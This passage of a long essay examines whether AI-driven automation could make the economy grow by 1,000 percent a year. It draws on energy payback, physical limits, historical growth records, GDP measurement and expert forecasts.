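| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time to reach 1,000%, no delays | Size by then | Time to reach 1,000%, six-month delays | Size by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 years | 3.5 times | 1.6 years | 8 times |
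| 3 | 3.1 years | 41 times | 4.9 years | 530 times |
| 5 | 5.1 years | 500 times | 8.2 years | 35,000 times |

If learning is slow and delays are long, the economy might run out of energy before it became large enough to grow by 1,000 percent a year.

It also matters a lot which product gets cheaper. One investment firm estimates that the cost of robots halves when cumulative production doubles, but it does not publish its data, and robots made up only 1.4 percent of output in Binder's fast-growing economy. Growth would speed up only if buildings, steel and power plants got cheaper too. People have been making those for a long time, so doubling cumulative production takes far more output. On the other hand, a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that experience curves measure how fast humans learn and could look quite different for more intelligent designers. That is a reasonable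 point, but it only shows that we don't know how fast such designers would learn.

### What living organisms show

Many bacteria and plants copy themselves from raw materials far faster than an economy growing by 1,000 percent a year would have to.

| | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | about 10 minutes |
| *E. coli* in a rich broth | 20 minutes |
| The fastest microalgae | a couple of hours |
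| Fruit flies | about a day, if every egg survives |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | under 2 days |
| Rats in good conditions | about 6 weeks |
| An economy growing by 1,000 percent a year | 15 weeks |
| Bacteria in the deep-sea crust | years |

In *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, Mehta and Kondev (2025) estimate how fast a cell could reproduce. The fastest imaginable replicator would have every molecule copy itself, so its doubling time is the number of chemical bonds in a molecule divided by the number the molecule can form per second. A bacterium's protein-making machinery contains about 7,400 bonds. At the highest measured rate, 20 bonds a second, copying it takes about six minutes. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* reproduces nearly that fast.

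Their purely theoretical estimate ranges from ten seconds to thousands of years, depending on how much energy a reaction needs to start. But the measured doubling times show that self-reproduction within 3.5 months is physically possible.

It is much less clear whether an industrial economy could do the same. Bacteria in a rich broth receive their building blocks ready-made. Mehta and Kondev estimate that a cell needs about ten times as much energy for each gram of growth if it has to make its own. Bacteria that live where energy is scarce can take years to divide. An industrial economy also has to make its own building blocks, since mines and steel mills must turn rock into usable material before anyone can build with it. The figure for rats is misleading because it leaves out the fields that grow their food. Binder's growth rates, by contrast, include the mines and power plants. Duckweed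 and algae are a fairer comparison because they need little more than light, water and minerals.

Organisms are also simple compared with an economy. Davidson and Hadshar accept that bacteria may be too basic to build complex machines, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit flies can respond to their surroundings, but they are weak and can't be programmed, so Davidson and Hadshar offer rats as a more cautious example. They suggest that artificial replicators might multiply first and then follow instructions from AI to make increasingly complex machines. They therefore take a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder is more sceptical about algae, which can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or carry energy over long distances.

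Populations stop growing when they run out of resources, and fast-growing ones run out very soon. A population that started with a single bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram and doubled every ten minutes would outweigh the earth in less than a day. The doubling times in the table therefore describe bursts of growth under good conditions, and an economy growing at such rates would face much the same limits.

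Evolution may not have produced the fastest-replicating design possible. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that evolution can't make a large short-term sacrifice to build infrastructure that would later let organisms replicate faster. Engineers can, so there is good reason not to treat the replication speed of rats or even bacteria as a limit for machines. But this isn't evidence that a faster design exists, let alone one that could make computer chips and power lines.

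### Limits on speed

A second reader of *The Industrial Explosion* raised a more concrete objection. A factory that runs on solar power can't copy itself before its panels have gathered enough energy to make another set of panels. Engineers call this period the energy payback time, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* examines it in detail. If a power system takes *P* years to produce the energy that went into building it, then

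growth rate ≤ 1/*P*

For an economy to grow by 1,000 percent a year, the payback time *P* has to be below 1/2.40 = 0.42 years, or five months. Today's large solar farms have a payback time of about a year. Binder estimates that it would be 1.6 years in an American economy that ran entirely on such farms, which would rule out 1,000 percent growth whatever happened in the rest of the economy. Oil and gas have payback times of only weeks, but burning them fast enough for such growth would do enormous damage to the climate long before reserves ran out.

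A solar farm takes so long to generate the energy used to build it mainly because its builders want it to last 25 years. Binder designed one to last only a year. Its panels are a thin plastic film, more like the sheeting farmers lay over soil than a normal solar panel, with light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film alone would generate the energy used to make it in just over a day. Including iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power line raises the total to about 10 days. If the materials were made with the least energy thermodynamics allows, the total would fall to about three days.

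Each addition to the calculation lengthens the doubling time. The factories that make the film, wires and batteries also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they are always new, so they have had little time to make up for that energy. Chemistry, heat and daylight cause delays too. Refining copper takes about a week, cast steel has to cool before anyone can handle it, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. With all this included, the shortest doubling time is 16 days, and it ranges from 9 to 23 days across four versions of the design. Even if every step in the supply chain lost another 12 days to transport and waiting, energy supply could double within about a month.

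With these figures, Binder's equation implies that an economy growing by 1,000 percent a year would use only about 8 percent of its energy to expand and replace such a power system. But nobody has built one. It would need a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale, and its battery catalyst, which has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, would have to last a year.

Solving the energy problem would not be enough either. When Binder made energy completely free in his model of today's production methods, the economy's growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then held it back. He doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much if technology improved. He thinks vehicles, robots and computer chips, which need much longer supply chains, could well be the tighter limit, but he has no comparable estimate for them.

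### Limits on size

Suppose that engineers solved all these problems and that output really did grow elevenfold every year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. If each unit of output goes on needing the same amount of energy, growth of 1,000 percent can last for

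ln 3,000 / 2.40 = 3.3 years

After three years the economy would be 1,331 times its present size, and it would hit the limit about four months later.

The time growth takes to reach a physical limit hardly depends on the limit's exact size. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, show that this time is the logarithm of the limit's size relative to the starting level, divided by the growth rate. At 1,000 percent a year, doubling the limit delays reaching it by 3.5 months. The times below assume that growth starts from today's energy use.

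| Energy supply | Times today's use | Lasts at 3% growth | At 30% | At 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's solar film on all the world's land | 330 | 196 years | 22 years | 2.4 years |
| The estimate for solar power on earth | 3,000 | 271 years | 31 years | 3.3 years |
| All sunlight that reaches the earth | 8,600 | 307 years | 35 years | 3.8 years |
| The sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,034 years | 117 years | 13 years |

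Materials might run short sooner. Binder's film would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium by the time it supplied between five and six times today's energy, less than nine months into growth of 1,000 percent a year. But seawater contains more iodine, and other cell designs might do without caesium. Tin would become scarce at around 55 times today's energy, and copper only once panels covered most of the land.

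Nuclear fusion wouldn't avoid the problem. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans hold enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, for about ten years of 1,000 percent growth. But almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the earth can lose only by radiating it into space, and the earth has to get hotter to radiate more. By their formula, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in about four years. Life would become very difficult well before that. After 2.7 years, the economy would release heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight the earth absorbs, enough to warm the earth by about 7 °C, not counting any effects on ice or clouds.

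Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that if energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from the planet or from its star. If energy use grew by 1,000 percent a year, the same total increase would take about four years.

Output could come to need less energy. Anders Sandberg argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that most of what people do is far from any thermodynamic limit, and that it isn't obvious why work such as establishing who owns a property should need much energy. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that today's type of chip could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Davidson and colleagues estimate that an entirely different kind of chip might be about a million times as efficient as today's.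 Heavy industry has much less room to improve, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy.

But each tenfold cut in the energy used per unit of output extends growth of 1,000 percent a year by only eleven and a half months. A thousandfold cut throughout the economy, not just in computing, would add 2.9 years. To keep growing at this rate for 30 years on earth, the economy would have to cut energy per unit of output by 88 percent every year.

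Moving into space would allow more growth. Davidson and colleagues estimate that collecting all the sun's light would provide about a billion times as much energy as solar power on earth, enough for another 8.6 years of growth at 1,000 percent a year. But builders would have to send equipment across the solar system, and long delays are very expensive at this growth rate.

Other stars are too far away to sustain such growth. Nachtrieb and Smith describe a civilisation that spreads outwards as a sphere and gathers energy from the stars inside it. To keep up with growth, the edge has to move at a speed equal to a third of the growth rate multiplied by the radius. At 1,000 percent a year, it would have to move at the speed of light once the radius reached 1.25 light years, and the nearest other star is more than four light years away.

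### Firm and uncertain bounds

The limits that energy sets on how long such growth could last are about as firm as anything in this subject, because they rest on the brightness of the sun, the way warm objects radiate heat and the speed of light. Their one weak assumption is that more output will keep requiring more energy. If people came to value things that take almost no energy, measured GDP could in principle keep rising after energy use had stopped growing. But an economy that makes physical goods could grow by 1,000 percent a year for only a few years, or perhaps a decade or so if it spread into space, whereas the growth modes of farming and industry lasted for centuries.

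The phase would probably be even shorter, because growth would first have to build up to that rate. In the example where three doublings halve costs, the economy is already 41 times its present size when growth reaches 1,000 percent a year, or 530 times with six-month delays. If energy use has risen in proportion, solar power on earth could then sustain that rate for at most another 1.8 years without the delays, and for less than nine months with them.

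The limits on speed are much less certain. The payback rule is firm, but the payback time depends on the design, and Binder's short-lived film cuts it from about a year to about 10 days. Davidson and Hadshar's upper bound of days or weeks depends on whether machines could combine the speed of a small animal with the abilities of an industrial economy. Binder's figure of 1 to 2 a year is best supported by data, but it leaves out new technology, and he expects AI to transform production within a few doublings. Whether an economy could double in 3.5 months probably depends most on how quickly improved factories could reproduce robots, chips and precision machinery. There is not yet an engineering estimate of this like the one for solar power.

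## The fastest growth on record, and whether GDP could register more

No national economy on record has grown by 1,000 percent in a year. The highest figure in widely used databases is 150 percent, for Equatorial Guinea in 1997, and another series puts even that year much lower. The fastest years have a few recurring causes:

| Economy | Year | Growth | Doubling time at that rate | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
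| Equatorial Guinea | 1997 | 95 or 150% | 12 or 9 months | New oil fields |
| Libya | 2012 | 104.5% | 12 months | Recovery from civil war |
| Guyana | 2022 | 62.3% | 17 months | New oil fields |
| Iraq | 2004 | 52.3% | 20 months | Recovery from invasion |
| United States | 1942 | 18.9% | 4 years | War production |
| China | 2004 | 9.1% | 8 years | Catching up |

### Oil booms and recoveries

Equatorial Guinea was tiny and very poor before companies began pumping oil off its coast in the 1990s. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*, a World Bank series, puts output per person in 1988 at $407 in 2010 dollars, so one large oil field could produce more value than the rest of the economy. Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* gives growth of 67 percent in 1996 and 150 percent in 1997, which together roughly quadrupled the economy. Trading Economics, using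 figures from the regional central bank, gives only 95 percent for 1997. Output later fell, shrinking by 37 percent between 2012 and 2023 according to Macrotrends.

Guyana is the best recent case of very fast growth. It began producing oil at the end of 2019, and by late 2023 its economy had tripled, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2023). Its growth of 62.3 percent in 2022 was the highest in the world. The World Bank's *Guyana*, a country outlook from April 2026, puts growth at 33.8 percent in 2023, 43.8 percent in 2024 and 15.4 percent in 2025. The finance minister gave a higher figure for 2025, 19.3 percent, as Newsroom's *BUDGET 2026* (2026) reports. Output grew by a factor of 3.1 over the three fastest years, 2022 to 2024, an increase that would take less than six months at 1,000 percent a year.

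Guyana has 0.8 million people and did not have to build its own oil industry. In 2025 its import payments rose by more than half because it imported a floating vessel that pumps and stores oil, the World Bank notes. Foreign customers then bought the oil. The world as a whole would have to make its own equipment and buy its own output. Guyana's non-oil economy is a slightly better guide to global growth. It grew by over 13 percent in 2024, while oil output rose by nearly 58 percent, according to the IMF (2025), but oil money paid for much of the non-oil growth through public investment.

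Recoveries from war are even less relevant. The CIA World Factbook's *Rank Order* table gives an estimate of 52.3 percent growth for Iraq in 2004, the year after the American invasion. An online table, *Hot countries Compared by Economy > GDP > Real growth rate*, lists 104.5 percent for Libya in 2012, the year after its civil war. An economy that has lost 51 percent of its output has to grow that much just to return to its earlier size. Most of the workers, oil wells and roads still exist and only have to be put back to use.

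### War production and catching up

The American war economy of the 1940s matters more, because the United States was already the world's technological leader. Its real GDP grew by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943. Government orders put idle factories and unemployed people back to work, employees worked longer hours, and millions of women took paid jobs. In 1944, with few people or machines still idle, growth fell to 8 percent.

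Single industries have grown much faster. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. That is close to the pace Binder calculates for an entire automated economy. But aircraft makers could take metal, workers and factories from other industries, such as carmaking, which stopped civilian production in early 1942. Full automation would remove the labor shortage that slowed the war economy, but if every industry expanded at once, none could get its materials by taking them from the others.

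Catch-up growth has lasted longer. Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that China, Japan and South Korea all kept up growth of around 7 percent a year for long stretches. Werker (2012), looking for lessons for Liberia, searched the data from 1960 to 2010 for countries that had averaged at least 10 percent a year over eight years. Eight years of 10 percent growth slightly more than doubles an economy, an increase that would take less than four months at 1,000 percent a year.

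These countries copied technology that richer ones had already developed, and moved people from farms into factories. The richest economies have no one ahead of them to copy. AI could change this by inventing products and methods faster than firms can adopt them, which would give every country a backlog of new technology to adopt. East Asia would then be a fairly good guide to how fast economies could grow, and there, decades' worth of existing technology brought growth of only around 10 percent a year. But people there had to learn new skills and save out of low incomes. Robots could copy skills from one another, so an automated economy might well catch up faster.

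### Industries that grow tenfold in a year

Companies occasionally grow by 1,000 percent in a year. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025, and for a few months in 2026 it grew even faster. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) tripled in one quarter to $30 billion, a pace that would multiply revenue by 81 if it lasted a year, and was approaching $45 billion by early May. OpenAI grew by 200 to 300 percent in 2025, but according to The Wall Street Journal, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier.

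AI use can grow faster than AI revenue. Google said in May 2025 that its systems were processing 480 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month, about 50 times as many as a year before. Its parent company's revenue rose by 12 percent over roughly the same period. Much of the AI use was free, and prices for the rest were falling.

Companies' growth usually slows as they get larger. Among fast-growing software firms, the growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles, according to figures from the investor ICONIQ. A firm that started out growing 1,000 percent a year would be growing about 30 percent a year after five to nine doublings. Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed much less than this pattern implies, but they can't keep that up indefinitely. World output is about $111 trillion a year, so a company with revenue of $45 billion that grew elevenfold every year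 would sell more than the whole world now produces in a little over three years. Either the company's growth would have to slow, or the rest of the economy would have to grow fast enough to pay for its products.

Suppose that an industry starts with 0.04 percent of world output, grows elevenfold every year and never has to cut its prices, while everything else grows by 3 percent:

| Year | Industry's share of output | Growth of total output |
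|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | |
| 1 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 84% | 330% |
| 5 | 98% | 839% |

This is Hanson's account of how a new growth mode takes over, compressed into five years. Total growth looks almost normal in the first year, so ordinary GDP figures are weak evidence that no takeover is under way. A small, fast-growing industry is also weak evidence that one has begun, because such industries are common and takeovers are extremely rare.

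For AI to pull the rest of the economy along, buyers would have to keep finding valuable uses for eleven times as much of it every year. Otherwise its price would collapse, as the prices of food and computing did, and people would spend the savings on things that improve slowly. The industry would also have to make its own inputs, because it now takes them from other industries, which works only while it is small. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that in the third quarter of 2026, American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent while investment in housing fell by 3.3 percent, because data centres squeezed out home building.

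AI would also have to be reliable enough to use without constant checking. Harford describes the "O-ring" effect, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A system that writes well for weeks and then makes a career-ending mistake may still need a person to read every page. Harford also warns that American growth fell after 1970, even though an economist in the 1960s could reasonably have predicted that it would double, since more people were going to university and computers were helping to design better computers.

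Moll and Imas think something similar explains today's boldest forecasts. People who predict double-digit growth, they write, may be extrapolating from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. That is plausible for anyone who works at a company that has just grown twelvefold, but it doesn't show whether their reasons are good.

### American growth in late 2026

The United States is the natural place to look for an early effect of AI on growth, since the largest AI companies are there. Its real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, and growth in the quarter itself was about 1.1 percent. In *U.S. economy grew at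 rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) links the strong growth to consumer spending, software and the building of AI infrastructure.

One good quarter does not establish a trend. Growth for that quarter was first estimated at 3.4 percent. In August, BEA (2026) was still reporting 1.5 percent for the second quarter. Brown's figures show that growth had also reached 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025, then fallen to 0.2 percent by the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the last quarter of 2026.

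Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better sign of automation, because it should rise as machines take over tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it rose by 2.4 percent, which is faster than the 1.5 percent average of the weak period between 2007 and 2019 but only slightly above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

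Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year. Growth of 1,000 percent would require factories to produce the machines, and so far they show no sign of speeding up. Much of the equipment for American data centres is imported, and GDP subtracts imports, so a boom in spending on foreign chips adds little to American output until someone uses the chips to produce something.

Even if American growth stayed at 4.3 percent, output would take more than 16 years to double. The annual growth rate would have to double almost eight times to reach 1,000 percent.

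### How statisticians add up an economy

It is far from obvious what growth of 1,000 percent would look like in the statistics. To combine haircuts, cars and software in one figure, statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending:

growth of real GDP ≈ *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + ...

Here *s* is a good's share of spending and *g* is the growth in its quantity. Whether the shares come from the first year or the second hardly matters when quantities and prices change only a little, but it matters a great deal when they change a lot. One method values both years' goods at the first year's prices, and another at the second year's. American statisticians use the Fisher index, which is the square root of the product of the two results. They then chain the growth from one period to the next so that the weights stay up to date.

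Suppose an economy spends $1 of every $100 on computing. Computing then becomes 1,000 times as plentiful and its price falls to a thousandth of what it was, so people still spend $1 on it. They buy the same $99 worth of everything else.

| Method | Measured growth |
|---|---|
| First year's prices | 999% |
| Second year's prices | 1% |
| Fisher index, one step | 233% |
| Fisher index, twelve monthly steps | 7.6% |

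At the old prices, 1,000 units of computing are worth $1,000, and the economy seems to have grown almost elevenfold. At the new prices, the original unit was worth only a tenth of a cent, so people were hardly poorer then than they are now. Monthly steps give a low figure because each increase is valued at roughly what people paid for it at the time. If the change took ten years, as most such changes do, total growth measured in yearly steps would be 7.7 percent, or less than 0.8 percent a year. If the price fell to a ten-thousandth of its original level, so that people spent only ten cents on computing, the total would be about 3 percent.

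Linking in small steps is usually the more sensible choice, because the thousandth unit of computing is worth much less to people than the first. It also sets a very demanding standard for growth of 1,000 percent. If fast-growing goods keep a constant share *s* of spending and nothing else grows, their quantity has to rise by a factor of

11^(1/*s*)

If these goods make up 90 percent of spending, growth of 1,000 percent requires 14 times as many of them. If they make up half, it requires 121 times as many, and if they make up a tenth, 26 billion times as many, although measuring GDP at the old prices would lower that last figure to 101. Measured GDP could therefore grow by 1,000 percent, but only if most of what people and firms spend money on became roughly that much more plentiful within a year, since growth in a single sector, however large, would barely show in GDP.

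### When most goods are new

All of these methods compare the same goods in two years. A product that didn't exist last year has no earlier price, so statisticians have to wait until it has been sold for two periods, compare it with the nearest older product, or estimate the price at which nobody would have bought it. At 3 percent growth, the errors are small because new products make up a small part of spending. In an economy that grew elevenfold in a year, most spending might go to products that didn't exist at the start. The official growth rate would then depend on the few goods sold in both years, such as haircuts and land, which probably changed least.

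Even slow change can cause very large errors in measured growth. The economist William Nordhaus compared the price of light itself with the prices of the candles, lamps and fuel used to make it, and found that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand. When an index overstates price rises, growth is understated. Moll and Imas likewise warn that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI. A free AI medical adviser as good as a doctor could make people much better off while reducing GDP, because they would stop paying for appointments.

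Physical measures avoid some of these problems. Energy use can be measured without prices, and nobody could mistake an elevenfold rise in it for a quirk of the index, which may be why Barnett and Sanders included energy in their bet. But an economy that became more efficient could grow without using more energy. The stock of robots, power plants and machine tools is closer to what Binder's growth rates describe. Adding up different machines requires prices, though, so it is simpler to track one essential item, such as the capacity to generate electricity.

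Computing power is easy to count, but it is a weaker guide to the rest of the economy than energy use or machinery. The total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips is already growing far faster than world output. If computing power rose elevenfold in a year while energy use and machinery barely changed, that would be a larger version of what is happening now. If all three rose elevenfold, the economy would be radically different, even if statisticians could not agree on a figure for GDP.

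## What experts, forecasters, bettors and bond markets expect

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth expect it to add less than 3 percentage points a year over the next decade. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 published estimates. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 points a year, and the other two are 18 and 30. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. If the American economy grew by 1,000 percent a year, it would reach a quadrillion dollars in about a year and a half.

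Both high figures come from models that assume very capable AI, and they are not quite predictions. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh got 18 percent by assuming that machines take over all work within 20 years. The 30 percent figure comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, because he thought such growth would take longer to arrive and the model might be wrong.

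Growth figures above 30 percent are rare. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* discusses a policy proposal called Plan A, which assumes 50 percent growth in 2032. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubted that figure, while Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI praised the proposal as the most accelerationist plan anyone had yet spelled out in detail.

Several of the low estimates rest on a formula that could not produce 1,000 percent whatever numbers went into it. It multiplies four things together:

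productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of value added

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the numbers that Daron Acemoglu put into it with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
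| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Even if AI could do every task at no cost, and all of them were worth automating, the formula would give a total gain of only 54 to 57 percent. The formula is an approximation for small changes. Its results are a reasonable guide to the effects of AI that does a modest share of today's work, but they aren't evidence against growth of 1,000 percent.

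### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's research institute published a more flexible model in September 2026. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, follow the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
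| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any of the three.

Growth could also exceed the extreme scenario. The model leaves out robots and stops in 2030. It gives automated research very little effect, because research still depends on physical work that AI can't do. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues think is probably too low. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who commented on a draft thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate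 how much AI could speed up technology.

The "extreme" scenario puts American GDP in 2030 at $44.4 trillion, far below what 1,000 percent annual growth would produce. A single year of such growth would take today's economy from just over $30 trillion to more than $330 trillion. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has called even $44 trillion by 2030 an outlandish prospect that would require singularity-like conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

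Anthropic sells AI, so it gains if people believe that AI will transform the economy. It also says that the model will inform the policies it proposes. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), Clark says that policymakers "should get ready to spend" if growth becomes that fast. But neither the modest scenario nor unemployment of 12 percent would help Anthropic advertise its product. Acemoglu and Moll, who both expect much slower growth, were among those who commented on the draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. Anyone can also change the assumptions and see how the results change, which is a better safeguard than good intentions.

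Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. They did not ask about growth, but estimated it by running the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 10 percent. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

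Opinions about AI varied widely. 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would. The growth figures come from applying one particular model to such opinions, so they are weak evidence of what Americans expect from the economy. Someone who thinks AI will soon outdo Nobel laureates might still predict growth of 2 percent if asked directly.

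### A survey that asked about growth directly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for growth forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

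Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as they do them now, though firms may not yet be using it widely. Economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance on average. Participants then forecast growth, both overall and on the assumption that progress would be rapid:

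| Average annual growth, 2045–2049 | Overall forecast | With rapid AI progress | 10th to 90th percentile with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

All the figures are medians, so the typical economist saw a one in ten chance that growth would exceed 7 percent if AI progress was rapid. One year of 1,000 percent growth, with 2 percent in the other four, would bring average growth over five years to 64 percent a year. No group's figures came near that, or even near 30 percent.

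The survey can't show how much probability anyone gives to 1,000 percent growth. When Karger and colleagues pooled the answers into one distribution for each group, they counted any growth rate above 10 percent as 10 percent, to keep a few very high answers from dominating the results. Some AI experts did forecast growth well above that cap.

Economists explained their low forecasts mainly by slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, some respondents in the fifth with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Others in that group doubted that American GDP would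 still mean much, since it is unclear whether it would include economic activity in space.

Slow adoption is a good explanation for low growth in 2030 but a weaker one for the late 2040s, because firms would by then have had more than 15 years to adopt machines that already surpassed people at most tasks. Binder's lowest main estimate for a fully automated economy is 26 percent a year. A forecast of 3.5 percent therefore requires the remaining human tasks, or people's reluctance to automate, to hold growth down for a very long time, which is possible but a strong assumption.

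The survey also has limitations. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The prizes rewarded good explanations, not accuracy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that showing participants charts of past growth as they answered may have drawn their forecasts towards the historical average.

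### Odds of 65 percent, and odds of four to one

In the 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy estimated the probability of explosive growth, which they defined as growth at least ten times as fast as the average of the past century, sustained for at least ten years. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance and Clancy 10 to 20 percent, both assuming that AI becomes able to do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu thought such AI about 80 percent likely this century, which makes his overall probability at least 0.80 × 0.65 = 52 percent.

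By the end of the debate, Besiroglu was recommending a range of 25 to 75 percent. He and Erdil later put the odds at about even in a paper. The opening chapter of their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", so their confidence in explosive growth does not depend on its coming soon. Clancy added that most of his 10 to 20 percent probability was for growth near the bottom of the explosive range. This is one of the few published remarks about how the probability is spread above the threshold, and it leaves very little for growth of 1,000 percent.

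People who stake money have more reason to be careful than people who only state an opinion. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, on a 15 percent rise in American output per person in any year through 2033, consists of three separate wagers:

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Expects no fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
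| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The stakes rise with inflation. The two sides also agreed to count only humans as people, in case statisticians ever add AI systems to the population. More people may have joined the bet since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Moll staked $80,000 against $20,000, with Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson supporting Moll's. Those sums would fit if Patel had joined on the same terms as MacAskill.

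At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if fast growth has a 20 percent chance. Someone who cares only about expected winnings would take MacAskill's side at any probability above 20 percent and Moll's at any below it, so 20 percent is a threshold, not anyone's estimate. Moll presumably puts the chance far lower, given his doubts about even 10 percent growth. The bettors also volunteered, and they may value the publicity. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety.

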